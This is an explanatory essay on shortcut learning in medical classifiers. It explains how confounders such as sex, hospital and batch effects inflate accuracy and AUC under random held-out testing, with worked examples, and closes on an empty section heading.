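# Shortcut learning on confounders: how classifiers exploit sex chromosomes and technical artefacts, and why standard test accuracy hides it

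## What a confounder is and what it means to learn a shortcut

In *Bridging the Generalization Gap*, Liu, Kannan and colleagues (2018) trained classifiers to detect cancer from blood samples, deliberately taking most of the cancer samples from women and most of the healthy samples from men. A classifier can do well on such data by identifying each person's sex, without learning anything about cancer.

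Shortcut learning happens when a machine-learning system solves its task using an attribute that was correlated with the right answer in its training data, such as the patient's sex, the hospital that took the scan, or the week a laboratory processed the sample. The problem is not limited to medicine, but as *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging* (2026) points out, it is most serious there because people expect a medical system to keep working at other institutions, on other populations and with other devices.

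### Training and testing a classifier

A classifier is a program that sorts cases into categories, such as "cancer" and "no cancer". Each case is represented by a list of numbers called features, such as the brightness of every pixel in an X-ray or the number of DNA fragments that a sequencing machine counted from each stretch of the genome. The label is the right answer for the case, usually a diagnosis that doctors have already made. During training, an algorithm adjusts the classifier's internal numbers until its outputs match the labels as closely as possible on a set of examples. The developers hope that the classifier will use the intended signal, meaning the information in the input that bears on the disease itself, such as traces of a tumour. But the training data contain only cases and labels, so they don't specify which features the classifier should use.

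A classifier may match its training examples well only because it has memorised them, so developers run a random held-out test. They set aside a random part of the dataset, train on the rest, and score the classifier on the part they set aside. Because the split is random, both parts follow the same statistical pattern, a condition called "independent and identically distributed" (i.i.d.). A common variant is k-fold cross-validation, which *How to remove or control confounds in predictive models* (Chyzhyk, Varoquaux and colleagues, 2022) describes as the standard tool. Developers split the data into k equal parts, train on all but one, test on the remaining part, and repeat until every part has been the test set once. They then average the k scores.

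The simplest score is accuracy, the share of cases that the classifier gets right. Accuracy misleads when one category is rare. If 95 of 100 people are healthy, a classifier that labels everyone healthy is 95 per cent accurate. Medical papers therefore often report the AUC (also written AUROC), which is the probability that a randomly chosen positive case receives a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one. A perfect classifier has an AUC of 1.0, while random guessing gives 0.5, as does labelling everyone healthy. Neither accuracy nor AUC depends on how the classifier arrived at its answers.

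### What makes an attribute a confounder

In prediction, a confounder is an attribute that is associated with the label in the data and that a classifier can read from the input, but that is not the intended signal. Sex was a confounder in the case above because most of the cancer patients were women, a blood sample contains DNA from the sex chromosomes, and the classifier was meant to detect cancer rather than sex. Both the association and the trace in the input are necessary. An attribute that left no trace in the blood could not have misled the classifier, however closely it tracked the diagnosis. Knowing a patient's sex would not have helped predict the diagnosis if women had made up half of each group.

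Chyzhyk and colleagues, who work on brain scans, put the same idea in symbols. Let *X* be the features, *y* the label and *z* some third variable. If *z* is statistically dependent on both *X* and *y*, a prediction of *y* from *X* may rely on *z*. They describe several ways this can do harm. Scientists may misread the result and report a link between brain structure and intelligence when the classifier has only picked up the person's age from the scan. The result may be true but worthless, since there are cheaper ways to find out someone's age. The classifier may also fail on later data in which *z* relates to the features differently.

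A narrower definition comes from Rao, Monteiro and Mourao-Miranda (2017), in *Predictive modelling using neuroimaging data in the presence of confounds*. For them a variable is a confound only if it affects the images and its association with the target in the sample differs from the association in the population where the model will be used. Gender therefore stops being a confound once the sample mirrors that population, even though it still affects the scans. This has the merit of tying the word to a definite kind of failure. It also makes the label "confounder" depend on facts outside the dataset, and here Chyzhyk and colleagues agree: what counts as a confound follows from the question that the investigator is asking, and the data cannot settle it. (Sometimes an associated attribute is perfectly legitimate evidence.)

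Epidemiologists use the word "confounder" more strictly. They usually want to know whether an exposure causes an outcome, and they use the word for a common cause of the two, as *Conflation of prediction and causality in the TB literature* (Romo, Barcellini and colleagues, 2025) defines it. For example, coffee drinkers might have more lung cancer than other people simply because smokers drink more coffee, in which case smoking would be the confounder. The traditional definition was any variable that precedes the exposure and is associated with both exposure and outcome. *On the definition of a confounder* (VanderWeele and Shpitser, 2013) explains that this is too broad, because adjusting for some of these variables creates bias where there was none. It instead defines a confounder as a pre-exposure variable that belongs to some minimal sufficient set. Adjusting for every variable in such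 a set removes the confounding, but adjusting for only some of them does not.

Sex in the cancer data would not count as a confounder under the common-cause definition. It affects the DNA in the sample, but its association with cancer came from the experimenters' choice of samples. In machine learning, the term also covers such cases. *Statistical quantification of confounding bias in machine learning models* draws the typical situation with arrows from the confounder to both the features and the target, then adds that the arrow to the target is not required.

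The two usages can even refer to opposite things. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), a survey led from TU Darmstadt, uses the example of a program that has to tell photographs of waterbirds from photographs of landbirds. Waterbirds mostly appear in front of water, and classifiers tend to learn the background. On a causal reading, the confounder is the bird's own build and abilities, since these determine both where it lives and which category it belongs to. That makes the confounder the signal the classifier is meant to learn. Many machine-learning papers would instead call the background the confounder. The survey recommends keeping the word for its causal meaning, which would be tidier, but *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging* (2026) still lists "confounders" as one of the current names for the whole phenomenon.

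The survey's distinction between associations that exist in the world and associations created by how the data were collected is more useful in practice. Waterbirds really do spend more time near water, but if only the waterbird pictures carried a photographer's signature, that would be an accident of collection. The association in the cancer experiment also came from how the data were collected. *Confounds in neuroimaging* (Weber, Teplin and colleagues, 2022) gives an example of an association that exists in the world and did not result from poor recruitment. The team tried to predict grip strength from the brain scans of 1,045 healthy young adults, training on 970 of them and testing on 75 from unrelated families. R², where 1 is perfect prediction and 0 is no better than always guessing the average, ranged from 0.108 to 0.536 depending on the type of scan and whether they combined types.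 After they corrected for sex, it ranged from −0.038 to 0.075. Men on average have a stronger grip than women, and the scans carry plenty of information about sex, which seems to explain most of the apparent link between brain and strength.

Some confounders in medical data are traits of the person, such as sex, age or ancestry. Others come from the site or institution. Liu and colleagues point out that if all the positive samples come from hospital A and all the negative ones from hospital B, nobody can tell whether a classifier is predicting the disease or the hospital. Confounders also come from the measuring process. Two scanners produce slightly different images, and laboratories see batch effects, which are systematic differences between samples that come from when, where or how someone processed them. Chyzhyk and colleagues note that patients tend to move more in a scanner than healthy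 volunteers do, so a supposed marker of disease may mostly reflect head motion. *SHORTKIT-ML*, a framework for detecting shortcuts in medical imaging, gives nearly the same list for clinical AI: demographic proxies, scanner or institution identity, and artefacts of acquisition. These categories overlap in practice, since each hospital has its own machines and draws patients from its own neighbourhood.

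### What makes a rule a shortcut

A confounder is a property of the data, whereas a shortcut is a decision rule that relies on a confounder and works only while the confounder's association with the label holds. A confounder does not always lead to a shortcut, because the classifier may ignore it. The classifier may also rely on the confounder only partly, combining it with the intended signal.

The term became common largely through *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020), which argued that many puzzling failures of neural networks were symptoms of one underlying problem. It defined shortcuts as decision rules that perform well on standard benchmarks but fail under more demanding conditions. In a toy example, the researchers trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always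 at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network could have sorted these pictures by shape, by position or by the number of white pixels, since the moons were smaller. It learned position, so it did very well on new pictures with the same layout but dropped to guessing when the researchers broke the link between position and category.

The example also shows why the definition needs the word "intended". Nothing in the training pictures makes shape the correct rule and position the wrong one, and Geirhos and colleagues concede that the intended solution depends on who is judging. Ye, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning*, define a spurious correlation as one between the label and an attribute that is "non-predictive" of it. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* objects that a spurious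 correlation can be perfect. This seems right, because if every cancer sample comes from hospital A and every healthy one from hospital B, the hospital predicts the label without error. That survey instead calls a correlation spurious if the feature is irrelevant to the task as people mean it to be solved, and says a shortcut appears when a model bases its decisions on such a correlation. *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (2026) still finds no unified formal definition.

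The vocabulary is not settled either, and researchers also call the same phenomenon dataset bias, simplicity bias or the Clever Hans effect. Clever Hans was a horse in early twentieth-century Germany that seemed to do arithmetic, until the psychologist Oskar Pfungst found that it was responding to unintentional cues in its handler's posture and expression. *Unmasking the Clever Hans effect in AI models* (Pathak, Gupta and Jain, 2026) treats "Clever Hans", "shortcut learning" and "spurious correlation" as names for the same thing.

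### Overfitting, leakage and noise

Several other faults can also make a classifier look better than it is, and they call for different remedies.

A classifier overfits when it learns peculiarities of its training examples that do not recur elsewhere. Suppose one pneumonia patient's X-ray has a speck of dust in the corner, and the classifier learns to predict pneumonia whenever it finds a speck there. A random held-out test reveals this, because the other pneumonia patients have no speck and the score drops. Geirhos and colleagues use this result to distinguish overfitting from shortcut learning. An overfitted rule works on the training data but fails on a random test set, whereas a shortcut works on both and fails only when the data change in a systematic way.

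Data leakage means that information from the test set has entered training. If a hospital contributes several X-rays of each patient and the developers split the images at random, images of the same patient end up in both sets, and the classifier can get some test images right by recognising the patient. Kapoor and Narayanan (2023), in *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science*, found reports of leakage in 17 fields, affecting 294 papers. They define leakage broadly. Their accompanying running list of cases, *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*, includes "sampling bias" and "illegitimate features", so some of what other authors call shortcuts would count as leakage there. The narrower sense is still worth distinguishing, because developers can prevent that kind of leakage by keeping all of a patient's images in the same set. Even a careful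 split would not remove the confounder from the cancer samples, since both sets would still contain mostly women with cancer and mostly healthy men.

Sampling noise is chance variation in who ends up in the dataset. Ye and colleagues count it among the sources of spurious correlations, and it can be considerable in small datasets. If half the population has a trait unrelated to the disease, then among ten patients and ten healthy volunteers, the number of people with the trait will differ between the groups by four or more about one time in nine. With a thousand people in each group, a gap of the same proportion (forty percentage points) practically never occurs. More data therefore reduces sampling noise, but it does not remove a confounder built into how the samples are collected. Geirhos and colleagues stress that opportunities for shortcuts do not disappear even when datasets grow by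 orders of magnitude. If a clinic kept taking its cancer samples mostly from women and its healthy samples mostly from men, the association between sex and cancer in its data would be as strong as before after ten thousand more samples.

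## Why a random held-out test cannot reveal the shortcut

A clinic with mostly female cancer samples and mostly male healthy samples would not learn of the problem from a random held-out test. The argument has three premises:

1. A random split gives the test set the same joint distribution of input, label and confounder as the training set. (The joint distribution is how often each combination occurs, such as a woman with cancer or a man without it.)
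2. The test score depends only on how well the classifier's outputs agree with the labels under that distribution.
3. Under that distribution, the confounder predicts the label at least as well as the intended signal does.

A rule that relies on the confounder therefore scores at least as high as one that relies on the intended signal, and developers cannot tell from the score alone which rule they have.

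The first premise holds by design, apart from chance variation. If 90 per cent of the clinic's cancer patients are women, a random test set with 100 cancer patients will nearly always contain between 80 and 98 women, and practically never 50. Stratified cross-validation doesn't change this, because it keeps the proportion of each label constant across the k parts but doesn't alter the mix of women and men within each label.

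Wadduwage, Jayakody and Zimianitis (2026), in *Beyond Perfect Scores*, warn that conclusions from the usual train-and-test procedure are questionable when the data are not independent and identically distributed. They are right, but the clinic's training and test sets do follow the same distribution. The patients on whom the clinic will later use the classifier may not, and splitting the dataset adds none of those patients to the test set.

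The second premise follows from the definitions of the scores. If *f*(*x*) is the classifier's output for the input *x*, and *y* is the label, then accuracy is the probability that *f*(*x*) = *y*. The confounder *z* does not appear in this formula, so it can affect accuracy only through the classifier's output. The same is true of the AUC.

The third premise depends on the dataset and is often false, but the score is ambiguous even when it is false. An accuracy of 80 per cent could come from a real marker of cancer, or from sex in a dataset where 80 per cent of the patients are women and 80 per cent of the healthy volunteers are men. A confounder that is weaker than the intended signal can also raise the score if the classifier uses both.

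### A worked example

Suppose a clinic has blood samples from equal numbers of people with cancer (cases) and without it (controls). Women make up 90 per cent of the cases and 10 per cent of the controls. From each sample, the classifier can detect the person's sex, which it always gets right, and a tumour marker, which is the intended signal. The marker is positive in 80 per cent of cases and 20 per cent of controls, and these rates are the same for women and men.

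In a random held-out test with 100 cases and 100 controls, a rule that calls every woman a case and every man a control gets 90 of each right, so its accuracy is 90 per cent. A rule that classifies by the marker gets 80 of each right, so its accuracy is 80 per cent.

In a balanced test, the confounder and the label are unrelated. Half the cases and half the controls are women, so the sex rule gets 50 of each right, which is no better than chance. In an inverted test, the association is reversed. Only 10 per cent of the cases are women and only 10 per cent of the controls are men, so the sex rule gets 10 of each right. The marker rule stays at 80 per cent on both tests because the marker is equally reliable in women and men.

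A trained classifier would probably use both facts. The best way to combine them is to multiply the odds that each one gives. Women are nine times as common among the cases as among the controls (0.9/0.1), and a positive marker is four times as common (0.8/0.2). A man or a negative marker gives the inverse ratio. The odds of cancer are then:

- woman, positive marker: 9 × 4 = 36 to 1
- woman, negative marker: 9 ÷ 4 = 2.25 to 1
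- man, positive marker: 4 ÷ 9 = 0.44 to 1
- man, negative marker: 1 ÷ 36 = 0.03 to 1

The odds of being a case are above even for women and below even for men, whatever their marker result. The combined classifier therefore labels every woman a case and every man a control, just as the sex rule does. No classifier can do better on the clinic's own data, but on a balanced test this one is right half the time.

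| Rule | Measure | Random held-out test | Balanced test | Inverted test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sex alone | accuracy | 90% | 50% | 10% |
| Marker alone | accuracy | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| Best combination | accuracy | 90% | 50% | 10% |
| Sex alone | AUC | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| Marker alone | AUC | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Best combination | AUC | 0.95 | 0.65 | 0.15 |

The combination has a higher AUC than sex alone because the marker still affects how the classifier ranks people, even though it doesn't affect the classifier's decisions.

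### Which pairs inflate the AUC

A stratum is the subset of samples that share one value of the confounder, for example all women. Each pair of a case and a control that the AUC compares either stays within a stratum or crosses between two, which makes it possible to write the AUC as a weighted sum. Kallus and Zhou (2019), in *The Fairness of Risk Scores Beyond Classification*, prove the general form:

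AUC = Σ P(stratum *a* | case) × P(stratum *b* | control) × AUC(*a*, *b*)

The sum runs over all combinations of *a* and *b*, and AUC(*a*, *b*) is the probability that a random case from stratum *a* scores above a random control from stratum *b*. With two strata there are four terms, which *Disparate Censorship & Undertesting* (2022) writes out in full. For the combined classifier in the example, the terms are as follows.

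| Case and control | Share of pairs, random test | Share of pairs, balanced test | Chance that the case scores higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Woman and man | 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 | 0.25 | 1.00 |
| Woman and woman | 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 | 0.25 | 0.80 |
| Man and man | 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09 | 0.25 | 0.80 |
| Man and woman | 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01 | 0.25 | 0.00 |

The 0.80 comes from the marker. When both people are of the same sex, the probability that the case has a positive marker and the control a negative one is 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64. The probability that their markers match is 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.32. These ties count half, which adds 0.16 and brings the total to 0.80.

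On the random test the AUC is therefore 0.81 × 1 + 0.09 × 0.80 + 0.09 × 0.80 + 0.01 × 0 = 0.954. On the balanced test it is 0.25 × (1 + 0.80 + 0.80 + 0) = 0.65. The random test inflates the AUC because 81 per cent of its comparisons are between a female case and a male control, and the classifier gets all of these right from sex alone. It always gets comparisons between a male case and a female control wrong, but these make up only 1 per cent of the total.

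A weaker confounder can inflate the AUC without changing any decision. If women were 75 per cent of the cases and men 75 per cent of the controls, sex would shift the odds by a factor of three and the marker by a factor of four. The best combination of the two would always make the same decision as the marker, so its accuracy would be 80 per cent on every test. But its AUC would be 0.88 on the random test and 0.80 on the balanced one.

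In the extreme case, all the apparent skill comes from cross-stratum pairs. *ROC Curves for Spatial Point Patterns and Presence-Absence Data* (2025) constructs a map with two subregions. Points are spread evenly within each, but more densely in one. A location's *x* coordinate predicts where the points are with an AUC of 0.73 over the whole map, but 0.47 and 0.50 within the two subregions. Cross-stratum pairs can also lower the overall AUC. *Decomposing Global AUC into Cluster-Level Contributions for Localized Model Diagnostics* (2025) points out that a classifier may rank well inside every cluster and still have a poor overall AUC, because its scores are not comparable across clusters.

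The same thing happens with real patients. Tsue, Mombourquette and colleagues (2023), in *Problems and shortcuts in deep learning for screening mammography*, trained a network on breast X-rays from an American hospital and a British collection. In the test set, 0.9 per cent of the American screening exams showed cancer, compared with 31.4 per cent of the British ones, because the British collection contained extra cancers. The network's AUC was 0.838 on the American exams, 0.892 on the British exams and 0.945 on both combined. The researchers call this higher combined score the "AUC paradox".

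The number of exams from each country explains most of the paradox. The test set had 692 cancers, 590 of them British, and 12,781 exams without cancer, 11,491 of them American. So about 77 per cent of all pairs set a British cancer against an American exam without cancer, and only 1.5 per cent were the other way round. The AUC was 0.367 higher on the first kind of pair than on the second, which, given the overall AUC, implies values of roughly 0.98 and 0.61. If all four combinations of countries had counted equally, the AUC would have been about 0.83, lower than in either country. The paradox can also arise within one country. At the American hospital, where cancer was more than ten times as common among diagnostic exams as among screening exams, another version of the network reached an AUC of 0.903 on both types together but only about 0.86 on each alone.

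Reporting the AUC separately for each stratum removes the inflation but can hide a different fault. In the worked example, the AUC is 0.80 among both women and men, which is as good as the marker allows, yet the classifier misdiagnoses every male case. Kallus and Zhou developed their formula to study this sort of gap in risk scores for criminal defendants. They fitted a model to the data behind COMPAS, a tool that predicts reoffending, and found similar AUCs for Black defendants (0.737) and white defendants (0.701). Yet when the model compared a Black defendant who did not reoffend with a white defendant who reoffended violently, it ranked the Black defendant as safer only 60 per cent of the time. With the races exchanged, the figure was 81 per cent.

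Garcia Santa Cruz, Husch and Hertel, in *The effect of dataset confounding on predictions of deep neural networks*, found the same gap between ranking and classification in chest X-rays. They mixed images of Chinese children with images of American adults and varied how strongly age group was associated with pneumonia. As the confounding increased, the AUC stayed high and tended to rise on held-out images with the same mix as the training set, but it fell on a balanced test set. In one version, where the association was 85 per cent, the AUC among adults on the balanced test was 0.73, only slightly below the 0.77 of a network trained on balanced data. But the network detected only 4 per cent of the adult pneumonias, compared with 75 per cent after balanced training. It could still rank adults by how ill they looked, but it classified nearly all of them as not having pneumonia.

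### Batch effects in simulated gene data

Soneson, Gerster and Delorenzi (2014), in *Batch Effect Confounding Leads to Strong Bias in Performance Estimates*, tested the argument by simulation, so that they would know whether there was anything to learn. To keep the data realistic, they used samples from a colon cancer trial in which gene expression, or how active each gene is, had been measured. They assigned the samples to two equal groups, as if to "treated" and "control", and simulated processing in two batches, so that the measured values of many genes differed between the batches.

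They set four levels of confounding. At the lowest, each of the two batches contained equal numbers from both groups. At the highest, the two groups were in separate batches. The other two levels, intermediate and strong, fell between these. They trained four kinds of classifier (random forests, support vector machines, k-nearest neighbours and logistic regression), each with two methods for choosing genes, and generated ten datasets for every setting. They then compared the error rate from cross-validation with the error rate on separate validation data, which had balanced groups and no batch effect.

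The clearest results come from datasets in which no gene truly differed between the groups, so no classifier could do better than guessing. On the validation data, the average error was close to 50 per cent at every level of confounding. Cross-validation also estimated an error close to 50 per cent when batch and group were unrelated, but its estimate fell as confounding increased, reaching 0 per cent when confounding was complete.

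When some genes did differ between the groups, cross-validation showed no discernible bias at the two lower levels of confounding and became misleading only at the higher ones. This fits the third premise. If the intended signal is strong and the confounder is weak, the classifier gains little from using the confounder. An association between batch and diagnosis therefore does not by itself make a score worthless, but a laboratory cannot tell from the score alone whether confounding has made it misleading.

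Soneson and colleagues also tried cleaning the data first with ComBat, a widely used program that estimates the average and spread of each gene in each batch and adjusts the values to make the batches alike. In the datasets with nothing to learn, cross-validation was still too optimistic at the intermediate and strong levels, probably because they had given ComBat the group labels so that it would preserve real differences between the groups. Where batch and group overlap, part of the batch effect looks like a group difference, so ComBat preserves that too.

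When batch and group were fully confounded, the error went in the opposite direction, and results on the test samples understated the classifier's accuracy. ComBat could not remove the batch difference while preserving the group difference, because the two were the same, so it made every gene's average equal in the two groups across the whole dataset. If a gene still happened to be higher in group 2 among the training samples, it had to be lower in group 2 among the test samples. The classifier therefore learned a pattern that was reversed in the test samples and often did worse than chance on them, although it performed at chance on the validation data.

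Simulations can exaggerate, but real laboratory effects provide similar evidence. In *Cautionary note on using cross-validation for molecular classification*, Qin, Huang and Begg (2016) used two sets of measurements of the same tumour samples, one with uniform handling and one without. By comparing the two, they estimated how much of each reading came from the tumour and how much from the handling. They then recombined these parts to imitate different ways of assigning samples to arrays, the chips that measure gene activity. When handling was correlated with diagnosis, cross-validation tended to underestimate the error rate. Normalisation, which is supposed to remove handling differences, sometimes made the underestimate worse. When they spread the two diagnostic groups evenly over the arrays, cross-validation was unbiased.

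A follow-up, *Empirical evaluation of data normalization methods for molecular classification*, found the underestimate with all three normalisation methods it examined. It gives a somewhat different explanation, that normalisation compresses the variability of the training data too much. Both explanations may be true, but only confounding explains the bias that Soneson and colleagues found, because it appeared before they corrected anything.

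### Choosing a model by its validation score

Developers usually train many classifiers, with different settings and features, and keep the one that scores highest on a validation set, which is another random part of the dataset. Liu and colleagues, for instance, picked their standard neural network by its validation accuracy. A random validation set cannot reveal the shortcut either, for the same reason that a random test set cannot, and this affects which classifier the developers choose as well as what they believe about it.

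Suppose the clinic in the worked example has trained two classifiers, one that uses the marker and one that uses sex. Collecting more validation data would make the clinic more likely to choose the sex rule. The marker rule would score higher by chance about 6 per cent of the time with 50 validation samples, but only roughly once in 500 attempts with 200.

Something similar happened in the simulations of Soneson and colleagues, which used nested cross-validation. An inner loop chooses the genes and settings, and an outer loop measures the result on samples that played no part in the choice. This is good practice, because the best of many candidates usually scores well partly by luck. But both loops took their samples from the same confounded dataset. In the datasets with no real difference between the groups, the final classifiers included almost no batch-related genes when batch and group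 were unrelated, and more of them with each increase in confounding. Their share rose fastest with the Wilcoxon test, which ranks genes one at a time. It rose more slowly with the lasso, a form of regression that considers all genes together and tends to avoid picking several that carry the same information.

The mammography networks show what the choice can cost. Tsue and colleagues trained a second version in which cancers and non-cancers came equally from both countries. On the pooled test set it scored 0.920, lower than the original's 0.945, so anyone choosing by that figure would have discarded it. Yet it was better in each country separately, with 0.861 against 0.838 on the American exams and 0.918 against 0.892 on the British ones. (The American difference could be chance, since that test set had only 102 cancers.)

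### Larger tests, repeated tests and outside data

A larger random test set makes the accuracy estimate more precise but does not reveal the shortcut. With 200 test samples, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the sex rule's accuracy extends about four percentage points either side of the estimate, and with 20,000 samples it extends less than half a point. Both intervals centre on 90 per cent, although the rule's accuracy on a balanced test is still 50 per cent.

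Large biomedical datasets can also contain few independent subjects. Wadduwage and colleagues describe studies with millions of cells from only tens of mice. If every diseased mouse lived in one cage and every healthy mouse in another, measuring more cells from those mice would not help separate the effects of the disease from those of the cage.

Still, a larger test set has the advantage of containing more of the people who break the pattern. In the example, 200 samples include only 10 male cases and 10 female controls, too few to conclude much about either group, whereas 20,000 samples include 1,000 of each. The combined classifier gets all of them wrong, but the overall score remains 90 per cent, so the failure becomes obvious only if someone has recorded each person's sex and looks at these groups separately.

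Repeating cross-validation helps even less. Developers may run it a hundred times with new random splits and average the results, which removes the luck of any single split. But every split has the same association between sex and cancer, so the average settles on the same 90 per cent. The repetitions also reuse the same people, so they add no more of the informative exceptions.

An external dataset, from another hospital or laboratory, is a better test because its joint distribution may differ. Whether it exposes the shortcut depends on how different the association is there. If 90 per cent of a second clinic's cases were also women and 90 per cent of its controls were men, the sex rule would score 90 per cent again, which would look like a successful replication. If both figures were 85 per cent, the rule would score 85 per cent, and many readers would attribute the drop to ordinary differences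 between clinics. The marker rule would score higher than the sex rule only if both figures were below 80 per cent.

Such repetition is plausible because people who assemble datasets face the same practical constraints and often handle them the same way. Garcia Santa Cruz and colleagues warn that external test data may have confounders of their own. They note that published work on COVID-19 radiographs most often took its healthy images from children and its diseased ones from adults. A shortcut based on age would still work on a second dataset assembled that way.

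Outside data can show whether a classifier relies on a shortcut if the data lack the association behind it. *Tumour-educated platelets for breast cancer detection* describes classifiers built to detect breast cancer from the RNA of blood platelets. The researchers had found a clear batch effect linked to the hospital of origin and could not correct it without losing performance. They then collected new samples from 37 women with cancer and 36 controls of similar age at a single centre, so that differences between hospitals could not separate the two groups. The two classifiers reached AUCs of 0.55 and 0.54, with confidence intervals that included 0.5. For the same reason, *Ten quick tips for ensuring machine learning model validity* recommends testing on new batches rather than merging all batches and splitting them at random.

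A poor external score does not prove that a classifier relied on a shortcut, though. *Making External Validation Valid for Molecular Classifier Development* used paired measurements to test one classifier twice on the same 64 samples. After conventional normalisation, its error rate was 39.1 per cent on the measurements with uneven handling and 28.1 per cent on those with uniform handling. Because the samples were the same, the gap came from the test measurements. Normalising with reference values from the training data instead narrowed the gap, with error rates of 29.7 and 26.6 per cent. The researchers suspect that published validation studies have rejected some useful classifiers for this reason.

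## Why training settles on the confounder

In the clinic's data, the most accurate classifier possible labels every woman a case and every man a control, so an algorithm that minimises error on those data can be expected to use sex. It is harder to explain why neural networks often rely on a confounder even when the intended signal predicts the label better, or perfectly.

*On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes an attribute's predictivity, which is how reliably it indicates the label in the training data, from its availability, which is how easily a model can extract it from the input. An attribute is more available if many features repeat it, if it varies over a wide numerical range, or if the model needs little processing to recover it.

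### How copies of a feature speed up learning

Logistic regression is a simple classifier that multiplies each feature by a weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability of disease. Training usually starts with weights at or near zero and adjusts them in small steps by gradient descent. At each step, the weight *w* of feature *j* changes as follows:

change in *w*ⱼ = η × average of (*y* − *p*) × *x*ⱼ

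Here *y* is 1 for a case and 0 for a control, *p* is the predicted probability, *x*ⱼ is the value of the feature, and η is the learning rate, which sets the step size.

For the clinic in the worked example, we code sex as +1 for women and −1 for men, and the marker as +1 for positive and −1 for negative. Both features then have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. At the start, *p* is 0.5 for everyone. The average of (*y* − *p*) × *x* is 0.4 for sex and 0.3 for the marker, so after one step the weights are 0.4η and 0.3η. Their ratio reflects how well each feature predicts the label.

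Suppose that *m* features copy sex. Each has the same gradient, so each receives a weight of 0.4η after one step. Together they raise the output for a woman by *m* × 0.4η, while the marker still contributes only 0.3η. Copies can also make up for a weak association. If women were 55 per cent of the cases and 45 per cent of the controls, a single sex feature would receive a weight of only 0.05η, but seven copies together would outweigh the marker. Changing the learning rate doesn't restore the balance, because the smaller rate needed to keep many copies from making the output overshoot also slows learning of the marker.

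This matters for genomic tests that divide the genome into bins of, say, 50,000 bases and count the DNA fragments from each. The X chromosome is about 156 million bases long, which gives roughly 3,100 bins. Women have two X chromosomes and men have one, so the counts in nearly all of these bins are about twice as high in women. The Y chromosome adds about 1,100 bins, although much of it is repetitive and hard to sequence. Each bin count is a noisy copy of sex, and a bin whose correlation with sex is *r* has the effect of *r*² perfect copies.

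A tumour can also affect thousands of bins, but much more faintly. Suppose 1 per cent of the DNA in a patient's blood comes from the tumour, and every tumour has one extra copy of chromosome 7, which is about as long as X. The counts on chromosome 7 rise by 0.5 per cent. If each bin varies independently by 10 per cent for other reasons, the average over the chromosome 7 bins would classify about 92 per cent of people correctly, slightly better than sex does in the clinic's data. But each bin's correlation with cancer is only about 0.025, so the 3,100 bins together amount to about two perfect copies. The first training step would move the output more than a thousand times as far along sex as along the chromosome 7 average, even though the average is the better predictor.

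This head start would not matter if training always converged on data like the clinic's, where no rule is right for everyone. Logistic regression would then have a single best set of predictions, and the copies would share a fixed total weight. But developers often stop training early, which preserves the head start. They also often penalise the sum of the squared weights, which favours a feature with many copies because a total weight of *s* adds only *s*²/*m* to the penalty when *m* copies share it equally. And with 62,000 bins and a few hundred patients, many sets of weights fit the training data perfectly. Gradient descent then tends towards the set with the smallest weights for a given separation of the classes, which again favours a feature with many copies.

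### Starved gradients

Once the classifier has learned to give women a 90 per cent probability of cancer and men 10 per cent, the error (*y* − *p*) in the formula is small for most people. The average gradient for the marker therefore drops from 0.30 to 0.11, although the marker is as informative as before. If sex matched the diagnosis 99 times in 100, the gradient would drop to about 0.01.

*On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) introduced the term "gradient starvation" for the way frequent features slow the learning of rarer ones. In *Gradient Starvation* (2020), Pezeshki, Kaba and colleagues formally defined one feature as starving another if strengthening the first reduces the trained model's response to the second. They proved that this happens when two features of unequal strength overlap in the training examples. Their proof covers classification into two categories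 and approximates a very wide network as a linear function of its weights (the neural tangent kernel, or NTK, approximation).

Their best-known experiment is weaker evidence for starvation than it looks, because colour predicted the labels better than shape did. They trained a network to tell the digits 0–4 from 5–9 in coloured images, where colour matched the label 80 or 90 per cent of the time. A quarter of the labels were deliberately wrong, so the digit's shape could give the right answer at most 75 per cent of the time. Accuracy was 91.1 per cent in training and 23.7 per cent after they reversed the association between colour and label. A second experiment is stronger evidence, because the network had to classify hair as blond or dark and the hair is visible in the photograph. It was right 94.6 per cent of the time overall but only 40.4 per cent for blond men, who made up 0.85 per cent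 of the training images.

### A bias towards simple rules

*The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (Shah, Tamuly and colleagues, 2020) tested whether networks ignore complex features when a simple one is present. It measured a feature's simplicity by the number of straight pieces the decision boundary needs. One threshold separated the two classes on a simple feature, while on a complex feature the classes alternated in five or seven bands, which took several thresholds to separate.

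Shuffling the values of chosen features between samples after training showed which ones the network used. Performance fell to chance when the simple feature was shuffled, but shuffling all the complex ones did not affect it, even when there were 249 of them. The same happened with images that had a handwritten 0 or 1 above a photograph of a car or truck. Four standard networks used only the digit, although one of them could classify the vehicles alone with 95.4 per cent accuracy.

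In a further version, the simple feature was right only 95 per cent of the time and every complex feature was always right. The networks still relied on the simple one and scored about 95 per cent on a random test. Trained without that feature, they reached 100 per cent. A confounder can therefore dominate even when it is the worse predictor, and developers would have little reason to suspect that a 95 per cent score could be improved.

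These datasets are artificial. Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023) point out in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks* that such demonstrations used semi-synthetic data because nobody had a general, rigorous definition of a feature. Pezeshki and colleagues suggest that the bias is not always harmful, since ignoring weaker features may protect a network from overfitting as long as the strong ones remain reliable.

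### Memorising the exceptions

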